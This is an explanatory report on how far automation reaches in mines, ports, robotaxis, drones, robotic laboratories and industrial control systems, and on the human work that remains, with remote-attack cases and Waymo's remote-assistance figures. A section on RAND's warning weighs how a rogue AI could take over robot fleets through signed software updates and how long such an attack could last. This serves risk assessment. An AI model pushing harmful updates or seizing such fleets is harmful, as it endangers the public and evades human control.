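Rio Tinto's ore trains in the same region run without anyone on board for most of their journey. Each is about 2.4 kilometres long and can carry 28,000 tonnes. A controller in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, sets the route, and computers on the train and in the control centre manage its speed and keep it clear of other trains, according to Rio Tinto's *How did one of the world's largest robots end up here?* (2019). Removing the drivers saves more than an hour on a typical trip, because the train no longer stops for them to change shifts.

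Rio Tinto's driverless train system stops a train if a wheel develops a fault or a coupling breaks, and someone then has to go out and fix it. The company has kept enough drivers to shunt and recover trains, according to National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

The Mining and Energy Union's *‘A catastrophic failure of safety systems’* (2024) describes a collision during a train recovery in May 2024. A loaded train of 240 wagons broke apart behind the 18th, and the company sent several crews to help. One driver took the front section away while others prepared to couple a relief locomotive to the remaining 222 wagons. More than four hours after the break, a second driverless train ran into the back of those wagons, derailing three locomotives and some wagons.

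The union believes that controllers sent the second train an override intended for a recovery locomotive. The override allows a train to approach a stopped one and relies on a driver to stop in time, but the second train had no driver. If the union is right, the danger came from mixing automatic and manual operation during the recovery.

Accounts of the crash differ, however. The news report *Fully loaded Rio Tinto’s autonomous train crashes in Australia* quotes the company as saying that nobody was in the vicinity. It also gives the rail regulator's early account, in which a recovery train hit the train it had come to collect. The union says six workers were at the front of the stopped wagons. That would put them about two kilometres from the impact, which may explain part of the disagreement, but they could easily have been working further back, closer to the impact.

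Driverless metros are more common than driverless freight railways. By 2018, more than 60 lines in over 40 cities could run with no staff on the trains. Paris had converted its oldest line, Line 1, to driverless trains by 2012, and added platform doors to keep passengers off the track.

Metro passengers, unlike freight, get on and off by themselves, but they can fall ill, hold the doors open or need help leaving a train stuck in a tunnel. In Copenhagen, where the metro has been driverless since it opened in 2002, roving stewards can drive a train by hand if the automatic system fails. Other staff watch the network from a control room and maintain the trains, track and platform doors. London's Docklands Light Railway also has no drivers in normal service, but an attendant on each train looks after the doors and can take over the driving.

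### Ships

Large cargo ships have a lot of automation but still carry a crew. An autopilot can hold the course for days, and on many ships nobody stands watch in the engine room at night because alarms will wake a duty engineer. The crew keep a lookout, check the cargo lashings, handle mooring ropes, fight fires and repair machinery. They need to be able to make repairs at sea because the ship may be a week's sailing from the nearest port, whereas on land a contractor could reach a broken pump within hours.

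Commercial vessels without crews are mostly small and carry instruments rather than cargo. The Irish company XOCEAN, for example, surveys the seabed for offshore wind developers using roughly car-sized boats that staff on shore supervise by satellite. The boats have no cargo to secure and can return to port for repairs, but people still have to launch, recover and maintain them.

Cargo ships have been automated more slowly. The *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship designed to sail itself, began carrying fertiliser along a short stretch of the Norwegian coast in 2022. It started commercial service with a crew, which its owner planned to reduce in stages. The route suits automation unusually well because the ship carries the same type of cargo between the same few quays.

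### Why closed sites automate first

The same type of vehicle can need a driver in one place and not in another. According to a truck company's engineer in Xinhua's *From test grounds to worksites, China scales up real-world deployment* (2026), heavy trucks in China mostly drive themselves in ports, mines and logistics parks but only assist a driver on highways. Controlling access to a site makes the driving simpler and lets the owner mark the routes, fence out pedestrians and give every other vehicle a transmitter.

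Uniform objects help just as much, but people often have to make them uniform. Workers may pack a container by hand at a factory, and others may unpack its varied goods at a warehouse. Amazon's robots can move any pod in the same way because someone has already put the loose items into it. A count of jobs at the port or on the robot floor leaves out this packing and unpacking.

Much of the remaining labour is at the points where one system hands over to another. Workers remove twistlocks between the ship and the yard, and control the last few inches of a container's descent onto another company's truck. Automating such a step may require several owners to change their equipment together. Containers with built-in locks, for instance, need modified cranes at every port where the locks are used. A mine, by contrast, can automate its trucks without requiring other companies to change their equipment.

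## Cars, trucks and drones

Public roads are harder to automate than mines or container yards because nobody can control who uses them. A car may meet a cyclist, a burst water main or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. But software drives thousands of cars in American and Chinese cities with nobody at the wheel, and it partly controls many of the cars that people drive.

People often confuse three ways of influencing a vehicle from a distance. A carmaker can send new software or simple commands to an ordinary car, remote staff can advise a car that drives itself, and a remote driver can steer and brake a car over a network.

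### Ordinary connected cars

A connected car has a built-in modem that links it to its maker's servers. In 2023 the market research firm Juniper Research estimated that 192 million were in service and forecast 367 million by 2027, about a quarter of the world's roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles.

Car owners can typically use a phone to lock their car, warm it up or find it on a map. The carmaker can often send the same commands, and sometimes others. General Motors, for example, can gradually slow a stolen car if the police ask.

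Software updates can change how a car drives. In 2018, after Consumer Reports criticised the brakes on Tesla's Model 3, Tesla sent out an update that cut the stopping distance from 60 miles an hour by 19 feet. Updates can also reach many cars. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 over their driver-assistance system, the remedy was an update. Some other makers' updates reach only the maps and entertainment, so an assessor should ask which computers in a given car model accept updates.

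Most connected cars couldn't drive across town by themselves, whatever software they received. Many have power steering and brakes that a computer can operate, but they lack all-round sensors and a powerful enough computer. Tesla's cars come closer. In June 2025 one drove from the factory in Austin, Texas, to a customer's home with nobody inside. But in January of that year Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had conceded that the company would have to replace the computers in many older cars before they could drive unsupervised, so those cars need a workshop visit as well as a software update.

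### Advice to a vehicle that drives itself

A self-driving vehicle's computer steers and brakes, and requests help from remote staff when it can't determine what to do. Aurora, a US company, runs driverless trucks this way. In a letter to the US senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) says its staff can advise a truck on problems such as an unusual road closure, but can't steer, brake or accelerate it. The truck follows the advice only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

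People still load the trailer, couple it to the truck and inspect both. A breakdown can also require a person at the scene. US rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning devices such as triangles within ten minutes, so Aurora sought permission for its driverless trucks to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in 15 US metropolitan areas. A June recall letter from the US road safety regulator, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (NHTSA, 2026), lists 3,871 affected vehicles. It covers only Waymo's fifth-generation system, so the whole fleet may now be larger. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026.

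According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February, when the company had 3,000 cars and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines.

The assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. These requests range in difficulty from checking whether the cabin is clean to working out how to get round an obstacle. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the car resolves most of them itself before an assistant replies, and that it can reject an assistant's advice.

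Seventy posts staffed around the clock add up to 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for a question. If a taxi driver would need 20 minutes per ride, including the drive to the pickup, the software has taken over about 91% of the driver's hours. This estimate excludes depot workers.

The kind of help cars need can change quickly. Motional, another self-driving company, told Markey that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in early 2026. The company attributes the change to better lane changing. These figures are shares of all sessions, so they don't measure how much the total number of sessions fell.

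The number of remote operators may depend as much on regulation as on what the cars can do. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025. The website Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, though they have since relaxed this. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed about 1,000 operators on duty.

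In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2026) disputes the industry's distinction between advising and driving. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that they should be judged by whether the car and its remote assistant are safe enough together. Waymo's assistants don't steer, so "driver" overstates their role. But a stopped car waiting for an answer depends on a person for its next move. This can cause trouble if hundreds of cars stop at once.

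### Waymo in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up.

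Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 200 questions arrive each minute and assistants can answer 140. After ten minutes, 600 questions are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait more than four minutes for an answer.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled during the December power outage. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* instead reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, citing Waymo data. The stoppage count is more plausible, because Waymo had only about 3,000 cars nationwide and one car can stop several times.

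In at least 63 cases, somebody had to go and retrieve a car. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately, according to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law.

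Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with more information about power cuts, so that cars could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. AI systems could probably do much of the assistants' work, and could answer thousands of short questions at once. But people would still have had to go out and retrieve some of the cars by hand.

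### Depot work

Waymo's cars each drive an average of about 190 miles a day, based on the company's February figures. The Jaguar I-Pace, long the main model in its fleet, had a rated range of less than 250 miles when new, so a car needs charging about once a day. Workers typically plug the cars in. Others clean the cabins and sensors, repair the cars and guard the depots. Waymo says its operations bring hundreds of jobs to the cities it serves.

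A car can't drive off if a passenger leaves a door open, so in an Atlanta pilot Waymo paid delivery drivers to close doors. Without depot staff, most of the fleet would probably run out of charge within a day or two, even if AI systems replaced every remote assistant.

### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had driven into a closed stretch of Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The order applied only to California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rides on city streets were unaffected. Waymo says that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and that across 270 million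 miles its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

An update can reach every car in a fleet without fixing the problem. Waymo paused freeway rides in May because its cars were entering construction zones. It made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the cars still drove into closures in November.

Restricting where cars go is much easier. After an incident on a flooded road in April, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood while it developed a permanent fix (NHTSA, 2026). The company could do this immediately because it owned all of the nearly 3,800 cars affected, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

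### Direct remote driving

Tesla allows remote staff to drive its robotaxis as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply to Senator Markey, the car must be stationary when the remote driver takes over, and can then go no faster than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training. Markey's office (2026) found that safety practices vary widely across the industry, so an assessor can't generalize from one company's remote staff to another's.

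Network delay is one reason for keeping the speed low. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its staff abroad. If the camera picture and the driver's command each took that long, the total delay would be half a second. A car travels 2.2 metres in that time at 10 miles an hour and 14.5 metres at 65, and it travels further while the driver reacts.

Remote driving at ordinary city speeds is possible with a good connection. Since 2024 the German company Vay has used remote drivers to deliver rental cars to customers in Las Vegas, who then drive the cars themselves. Each remote driver controls one car at a time, so every delivery still needs a driver, though not one in the car.

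### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. Pilots steer these drones using live video from an onboard camera. In January 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that drones had made about 820,000 video-confirmed hits in 2025.

Automatic control loops keep every drone steady by adjusting its motors hundreds of times a second, far faster than a pilot could. The pilot usually decides where the drone goes, though some models can finish a flight by themselves after a person has chosen the target. Long-range drones mostly follow a route that people planned beforehand.

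Each flight also takes work on the ground. A frontline crew often includes a pilot, a second operator and a technician. They carry the drones to a launch position, fit the batteries, load and check the drones, and send them off. Most small attack drones don't return, so the crew has to prepare another one for the next flight. Reconnaissance and cargo drones come back, and somebody has to collect, recharge and repair them. Software that took over all the steering would save the pilot's time but leave most of these jobs to people.

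### Delivery and farm drones

Civilian drones often fly with less human control than military ones, because nobody is trying to jam or shoot them down. The US company Zipline had made more than two million deliveries by early 2026 with aircraft that fly their routes automatically. At the bases for its older model, workers fit the battery and wings, load the package, run the checks and place the aircraft on a catapult. Its newer model can recharge at a dock, but people generally still pack the goods. Aviation rules also affect how many aircraft one person may supervise.

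The Chinese company DJI estimated that about 400,000 of its farm drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. Many of them spray crops. Software plans a path back and forth across the field, and the drone can fly it with almost no human help. With a full load, however, it typically lands after about ten minutes, so a person has to refill the tank and change the battery about six times an hour.

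### Could an update turn robots over to a hostile AI?

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US policy research organisation, warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary that uses AI, or a rogue AI. Their count includes self-driving vehicles, drones and mobile robots such as those in warehouses, but not factory arms, which are fixed in place.

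The argument starts from the observation that robots and AI are both becoming more common and more capable. If many robots share a weakness, someone who exploits it could command all of them at once. Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about future robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and enough onboard computing power to run an advanced AI. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, but want governments to act before such machines are widespread.

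Updates can reach whole fleets. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) describes a recall of 3,067 cars whose software could make them drive past stopped school buses. Waymo had updated all of them more than three weeks before the regulator announced the recall. But Waymo ran that entire fleet, while the millions of robots in RAND's count come from many makers and use different software, and some rarely connect to the internet.

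Makers normally sign their updates, which means using a secret key to compute a code from the file. The vehicle checks the code with a matching public key and rejects the update if anyone has altered it. This makes it much harder for an outsider to send a false update, but a genuine one can still do harm. In November 2023 the US carmaker Rivian sent out the wrong version of an update and disabled the screens in some of its vehicles, though people could still drive them. An AI system that wrote and released software for a manufacturer might be able to send a harmful update without breaking in. An assessor should therefore find out who can approve a release and whether the maker tries each update on a few vehicles first.

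Hardware also limits what an attacker could do with a hacked robot. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also think robots without powerful onboard computers would be less useful to an attacker. This may understate the risk from simple robots, because an AI in a data centre could send them commands over a network, but the owner could then interrupt the attack by cutting the connection.

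The last column of the table gives rough times for machines that start fully charged and in good order.

| Machine | What it can do with nobody aboard | Who normally issues updates | When it next needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected cars | Lock, unlock, heat the cabin | Carmaker | Before it can go anywhere |
| Waymo robotaxi | Drive across a city | Waymo | Within about a day, to charge |
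| DJI spraying drone | Fly a planned route over a field | DJI | After about ten minutes |
| Amazon shelf-carrying robot | Move goods around one warehouse | Amazon | After a fault, since it charges itself |

A lasting robot uprising is implausible with today's machines because people would have to keep charging and repairing the robots that were attacking them. A short attack is much more plausible. In San Francisco, stopped robotaxis delayed an ambulance, and cars under hostile control could do far more harm before their batteries ran down.

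Robots may also do more of their own maintenance. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot that could change its own battery. The robot would still need charged batteries and spare parts, but each such advance means an attack could last longer.

One of RAND's suggested safeguards is to allow updates only while a robot is plugged into an authorised charging station. This would stop anyone from updating a moving car and make it harder for outsiders to insert their own software. But it would do little against a harmful update signed by the manufacturer. Waymo's cars charge about once a day, so such an update could still reach nearly all of them within a day or so. Depending on how regulators defined an update, the rule could also delay urgent safety measures such as the flood restrictions Waymo introduced in April.

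## Laboratories run by software

Much of the work in a biology or chemistry laboratory is measuring out small amounts of liquid, mixing them, keeping them warm and measuring the results. Machines can do all of this if the liquids come in standard containers. The usual one is the microplate, a plastic tray slightly smaller than a postcard, with rows of small wells that serve as test tubes. With machines doing this work, a customer can run an experiment without entering the building.

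### From a protocol to a set of numbers

The customer first writes a protocol, or list of instructions. A colleague could follow "mix gently", but for a machine the protocol has to specify details such as the rotations per minute and the mixing time, according to The Guardian. Customers can also ship their own samples to the laboratory, R&D World reports.

The US company Ginkgo Bioworks has a laboratory of this kind in Boston. Each instrument sits in its own cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries plates between carts. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how the laboratory tested recipes for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells.

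Software first checked that the laboratory had every ingredient and that the volumes would fit in the wells. Another program turned the design into commands for the instruments and scheduled it alongside other work. Machines then filled each well with 20 microlitres of liquid, less than half a drop:

- 2 microlitres of a basic buffer solution
- up to 11 microlitres of the ingredients that varied between recipes, which one machine moved as tiny droplets using pulses of sound
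- 2 microlitres of DNA carrying the instructions for the protein
- 5 microlitres of lysate, the contents of broken-up bacteria

After a 30-second shake, most plates spent 20 hours in an incubator at 30°C. The test protein glows green under blue light, so an instrument could measure how much protein each well contained by comparing its brightness with that of wells holding known amounts. Software sent the results back as a data file.

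Each 384-well plate tested 78 recipes, with four wells for each. The other 72 wells held the known amounts and other controls. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, so a crowded schedule could unintentionally change the conditions of an experiment.

### Who chooses the next experiment

A cloud laboratory runs the protocols its customers send. In a self-driving laboratory, software also analyses the results and chooses the next experiment. The same equipment can serve as both, depending on whether people or software write the protocols.

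One way for software to choose is to score every possible experiment and run the one with the highest score. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

score = expected usefulness + *a* × expected information − *b* × cost − *c* × risk,

where people set *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose one experiment slightly changes the best recipe so far and rates 5 for usefulness and 1 for information. Another tries an unexplored mixture and rates 2 and 6. If cost and risk are the same, the software chooses the first when *a* is 0.5 and the second when *a* is 1. A large language model can instead read the results and reason in words about what to try.

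Only a handful of cloud laboratories appear to accept outside customers, though there seems to be no register of them. One is Emerald Cloud Lab. The jobs site Simplify lists it as having more than 230 instruments in Austin, Texas, and 232 employees in the second quarter of 2026. That is about one employee per instrument, within the range estimated above for TSMC's chip plant in Arizona, though Emerald's figure must include programmers and office staff.

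Emerald Cloud Lab's *Transcend the LAB* calls such laboratories "fully software controlled". Carnegie Mellon University, whose cloud laboratory is based on Emerald's platform, says that "robots and technicians" carry out the experiments on more than 130 pieces of equipment. A remote customer may not be able to tell which steps a technician did, so being able to order an experiment online does not show that software can run it without people.

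It is not yet clear how many customers want to buy experiments through cloud laboratories. Strateos had more than 200 instruments in California that customers could use through a web browser, but in April 2023 it switched to building cloud laboratories on customers' own sites, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023). Ginkgo moved towards cloud laboratories. Hoodline's *Boston Biotech Ginkgo Dumps Benches for Robot Labs and Cloud Cash* (2026) reports that it is now concentrating on autonomous laboratories, both its own and ones at customers' sites. Its cloud laboratory opened with more than 70 instruments, but the company's revenue in the previous quarter had fallen 24% to $33 million, according to Rallies' *Ginkgo Bioworks Q4 Revenue Falls to $33M*.

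No reliable figure seems to exist for the share of common laboratory methods that these companies cover. Instrument counts don't measure this, because a laboratory may own ten of the same machine. Even if a laboratory could automate 95% of the steps that scientists use, there would be only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it could automate all of an experiment with 20 steps chosen at random. Work that fits in microplates is the easiest to automate, while dissecting tissue or handling an oddly shaped sample is much harder.

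### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo published the results of connecting the GPT-5 model to Ginkgo's laboratory to make the green protein as cheaply as possible. GPT-5 designed a batch of plates, the laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next batch. This process ran for six rounds over six months.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates. Each reaction was a different mixture, and most were tested in several wells, which produced almost 150,000 measurements. Smith and colleagues attribute 480 of the plates and 29,527 of the mixtures to GPT-5's six rounds, though their figures for the separate rounds add up to only 28,008 mixtures. The other plates presumably include pilot runs and follow-up tests. By any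 of these counts, the project tested far more mixtures than the previous record holder's, which tested 1,231.

The cost of making the protein fell 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. But the $422 figure comes from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes, which get more oxygen than microplates. In the 384-well plates that the robots used, the same recipe made less than a tenth as much protein per litre.

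GPT-5 also wasn't responsible for the whole saving. Lysate and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the previous best recipe. The new recipe used less of both, but the amounts were the same in nearly every well, so they seem to have come from the standard protocol that Ginkgo's staff wrote. A litre of the new mixture cost about 23% less than a litre of the old one, mostly because it contained less lysate and DNA. The rest of the saving came from the higher yield.

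Even the higher yield is hard to attribute to any one change. Before the fourth round, the team gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper describing the previous record, and also improved the DNA and the lysate. Performance then jumped. Michael Jewett, who led the team behind the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*).

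There is better evidence that GPT-5 understood the chemistry. Before it had seen Jewett's paper, it suggested replacing some expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper ones, the same substitution central to his team's saving. When Ginkgo Bioworks tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, the recipe produced detectable amounts of nine. The company says it now sells an improved mixture from the project.

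Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 made a mistake converting units, and every well in the design contained only two sugars. This 0.4% error rate applies to designs that had already passed the software checks. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed because some would fail the checks.

These checks matter more in a laboratory than in purely digital work, because a wrong command can break equipment or waste scarce material, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. Ginkgo's team limited GPT-5 to choosing recipes and didn't let it write the instructions for the instruments.

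Google has gone further. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes an AI agent that designs molecules, plans tests, has a liquid-handling robot run them and revises its plans. A continuously updated model of the workbench tracks the position of the robot's arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending a command, the software checks for problems such as a collision or an attempt to draw liquid from an empty well.

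In one series of tests, Google's agent identified a molecule as an improvement, but control experiments showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round. The system is still a research prototype, and scientists review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot.

### Proteins designed by AI and tested by other companies

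In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether its newer models could design proteins, while others did the laboratory work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence that the designs bound to all five target proteins. A protein that binds to a chosen target can be a starting point for a medicine.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. OpenAI did the laboratory tests with Onava, a protein company. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, one of the specialised design models, reported 19%, though the two tests may not have used the same standard for binding.

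Success rates were much higher when GPT-6 models only had to redesign part of a protein that already bound its target. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 bound their targets (70%), as did 179 of 272 redesigned antibody fragments (66%).

Anthropic ran a similar test of its Claude models. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that two models working on 15 targets in a single session achieved hit rates of 22.6% and 26.7%. The rate rose to 35.1% when Claude worked on each target separately. A typical design project achieves 10–15%. Because many of the targets were well studied, these rates may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

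Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience did the laboratory work for Anthropic. Adaptyv Bio says it received anonymised designs, so it didn't know which model had produced each one. It uses an automated workflow to measure how strongly each protein binds. An AI system can therefore order physical experiments by sending a file and paying a bill, as it can with a machined part.

### Coscientist and A-Lab

Software was choosing experiments long before language models could. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) traces the idea to the 1970s and 1980s, when programs adjusted the conditions of chemical reactions in response to the results. In a later system, a robot moved around an ordinary chemistry laboratory.

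Coscientist, an early system based on a language model, was described by Boiko and colleagues in 2023. It used GPT-4 to search the internet and equipment manuals, write code and run chemistry experiments, including reactions that use a palladium catalyst to join two molecules. The model made the experimental decisions, but people still carried the plates between instruments.

A-Lab, at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes solid materials. Robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and examine them with X-rays, and software uses the results to decide what to try next. In 2023, its creators reported in a *Nature* paper that it had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the journal later corrected the paper, after outside researchers questioned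 whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

The dispute was largely about identifying the products. A-Lab identifies each powder from the pattern of X-rays the powder scatters. Critics argued that many of the supposedly new materials were probably known compounds with less orderly arrangements of atoms, which can give a very similar pattern. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* concludes that A-Lab made target compounds under corrected criteria, but that whether it discovered 43 new materials remains unsettled. The robots had made and measured real powders without people, so the episode is weak evidence against laboratory automation, though it does show that rapid automated experiments can quickly produce wrong conclusions.

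### The work left to people

| Step | Who usually does it | How far automation has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Make and stock ingredients | Staff and suppliers | Machines help, but people connect the steps |
| Load and unload the system | Staff | Little, in Ginkgo's trial |
| Move samples between instruments | Robots or technicians | Largely automated for microplates |
| Clear faults | Staff, sometimes remotely | Software prevents or resets some |
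| Check customers and orders | Staff | Software can do some of the screening |
| Check plans and results | Scientists | AI does a growing share |

Smith and colleagues say that human work in the GPT-5 trial was mostly limited to preparing, loading and unloading supplies, but preparing them took a lot of work. To make lysate, Ginkgo grew bacteria in five-litre vessels, then washed, froze and thawed the cells, broke them open and spun out the debris. Another company produced the DNA in bulk. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 extra ingredients. The team bought those they could find for sale, but most of the enzymes it suggested weren't available.

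People also had to fix problems that GPT-5 could only point out. In the first round, wells with identical recipes gave very different results, and GPT-5 flagged this in its notes. Staff then tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several, for example diluting some so that the machine could dispense them more accurately. This cut the typical variation within a plate to 17%, from more than 40% on some early plates.

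People can handle some faults remotely. When a rack jams or a powder runs out at A-Lab at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. Somebody still has to go in to wipe up a spill or refill a powder. Robots can sometimes operate equipment that has no network connection, but people have to set them up to do it. Early on, the A-Lab team attached a fake finger to a machine that the robots couldn't start.

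Cloud laboratories also say they accept only customers they trust, so somebody has to decide whom to trust. Software can check an order against a list of rules, but a person may need to follow up on an unusual request. This step may well remain after robots take over the manual work, because a laboratory can require a person's approval for an order that its machines could run immediately.

Laboratories may have little financial reason to automate the remaining manual jobs. Smith and colleagues report that supplies, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. If wages are a small part of the cost, a robot that unpacks boxes won't save much money, but it could still let the laboratory run unattended for much longer.

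During its last three rounds, the GPT-5 project ran about four plates a day. At that rate, if staff loaded supplies for ten plates on a Friday evening, they would last until Monday morning. The whole project needed only a little over a litre of lysate, not counting waste, but Ginkgo stores it at −80°C, and lysate generally doesn't keep well once thawed. To run through a weekend, the laboratory would need either a freezer that robots could open and a way to thaw each portion on time, or somebody to come in.

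## What remote intrusions have done to physical equipment

The public record of intrusions is a rough test of how much remote commands alone can do to physical equipment, because intruders often want a plant to stop working and usually have nobody on site. Most other people who operate a plant remotely want to keep it running and have colleagues there to help.

Losing a service, such as water or heat, is different from losing remote control of the equipment that provides it. A town can have its water back within two hours while staff continue to run the treatment plant by hand for days.

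### Broken machines

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that a small fault can wreck the machine. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated from UN inspectors' figures that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Nobody outside Iran knows how many of those Stuxnet broke, because that type of centrifuge often failed anyway. Technicians installed new machines, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

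According to later press reports, the attackers needed an insider's help to get Stuxnet into the plant. If so, the most famous case of software damaging physical equipment also depended on a person with access to the site.

The German case is more dramatic but much harder to check. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security wrote in its review of 2014 that intruders at a steel mill had caused so many control failures that staff couldn't shut down a blast furnace properly, and that the damage was massive. It didn't name the mill or say when the intrusion happened, what broke, or how long the repairs took. No company has come forward, so the only evidence is a few sentences from one competent agency.

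In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three Iranian steelmakers. It published footage, apparently from a camera at Khuzestan Steel, in which workers leave the area and a machine then pours molten metal onto the floor, starting a fire. The company stopped work for a time, but its chief executive said staff had prevented any damage to the production lines. Both sides had reasons to distort what happened. The footage makes a fire quite credible, but it doesn't show how much equipment the company had to replace.

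### Power and heat in Ukraine

The Ukrainian cases are better documented because the utilities admitted them and outside investigators examined the evidence. On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, and about 225,000 customers of three regional companies lost power for up to six hours. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The intruders had also disabled equipment that linked the control rooms to some substations, and more than two months later staff still had to operate some breakers on site.

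Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation north of Kyiv lost about 200 megawatts of load, roughly a fifth of the capital's consumption at that hour. Staff switched to manual operation and restored all of it in about 75 minutes.

In 2016 a program sent the commands to open the breakers, which people had done themselves over a remote connection in 2015. The automated attack caused a shorter outage, but the industrial security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had also hoped to damage equipment while staff were restoring power, and that errors in their software prevented this.

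Heating fails more slowly than electricity but also takes longer to restore. In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv went without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, which published the case that July using information from Ukraine's security service, reported that the heating controllers had begun giving false measurements, and that correcting the problem took nearly the whole two days. Local controllers can normally keep buildings warm without a remote connection, but Lviv's could not because they were relying on wrong information.

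### A poisoning that probably didn't happen

In February 2021 a Florida sheriff announced that an intruder had raised the setpoint for sodium hydroxide (lye) at Oldsmar's water treatment plant from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the number change and put it back at once. The sheriff said the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the problem.

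Even on this account, the command did not affect anyone's water. In 2023 Oldsmar's former city manager called the episode a "non-event" that had lasted two minutes and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused it. By then, people had cited Oldsmar for two years as a standard example of an attempt to poison a town. The episode still shows that an operator can catch a bad setpoint, whoever entered it.

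### A dam valve in Norway

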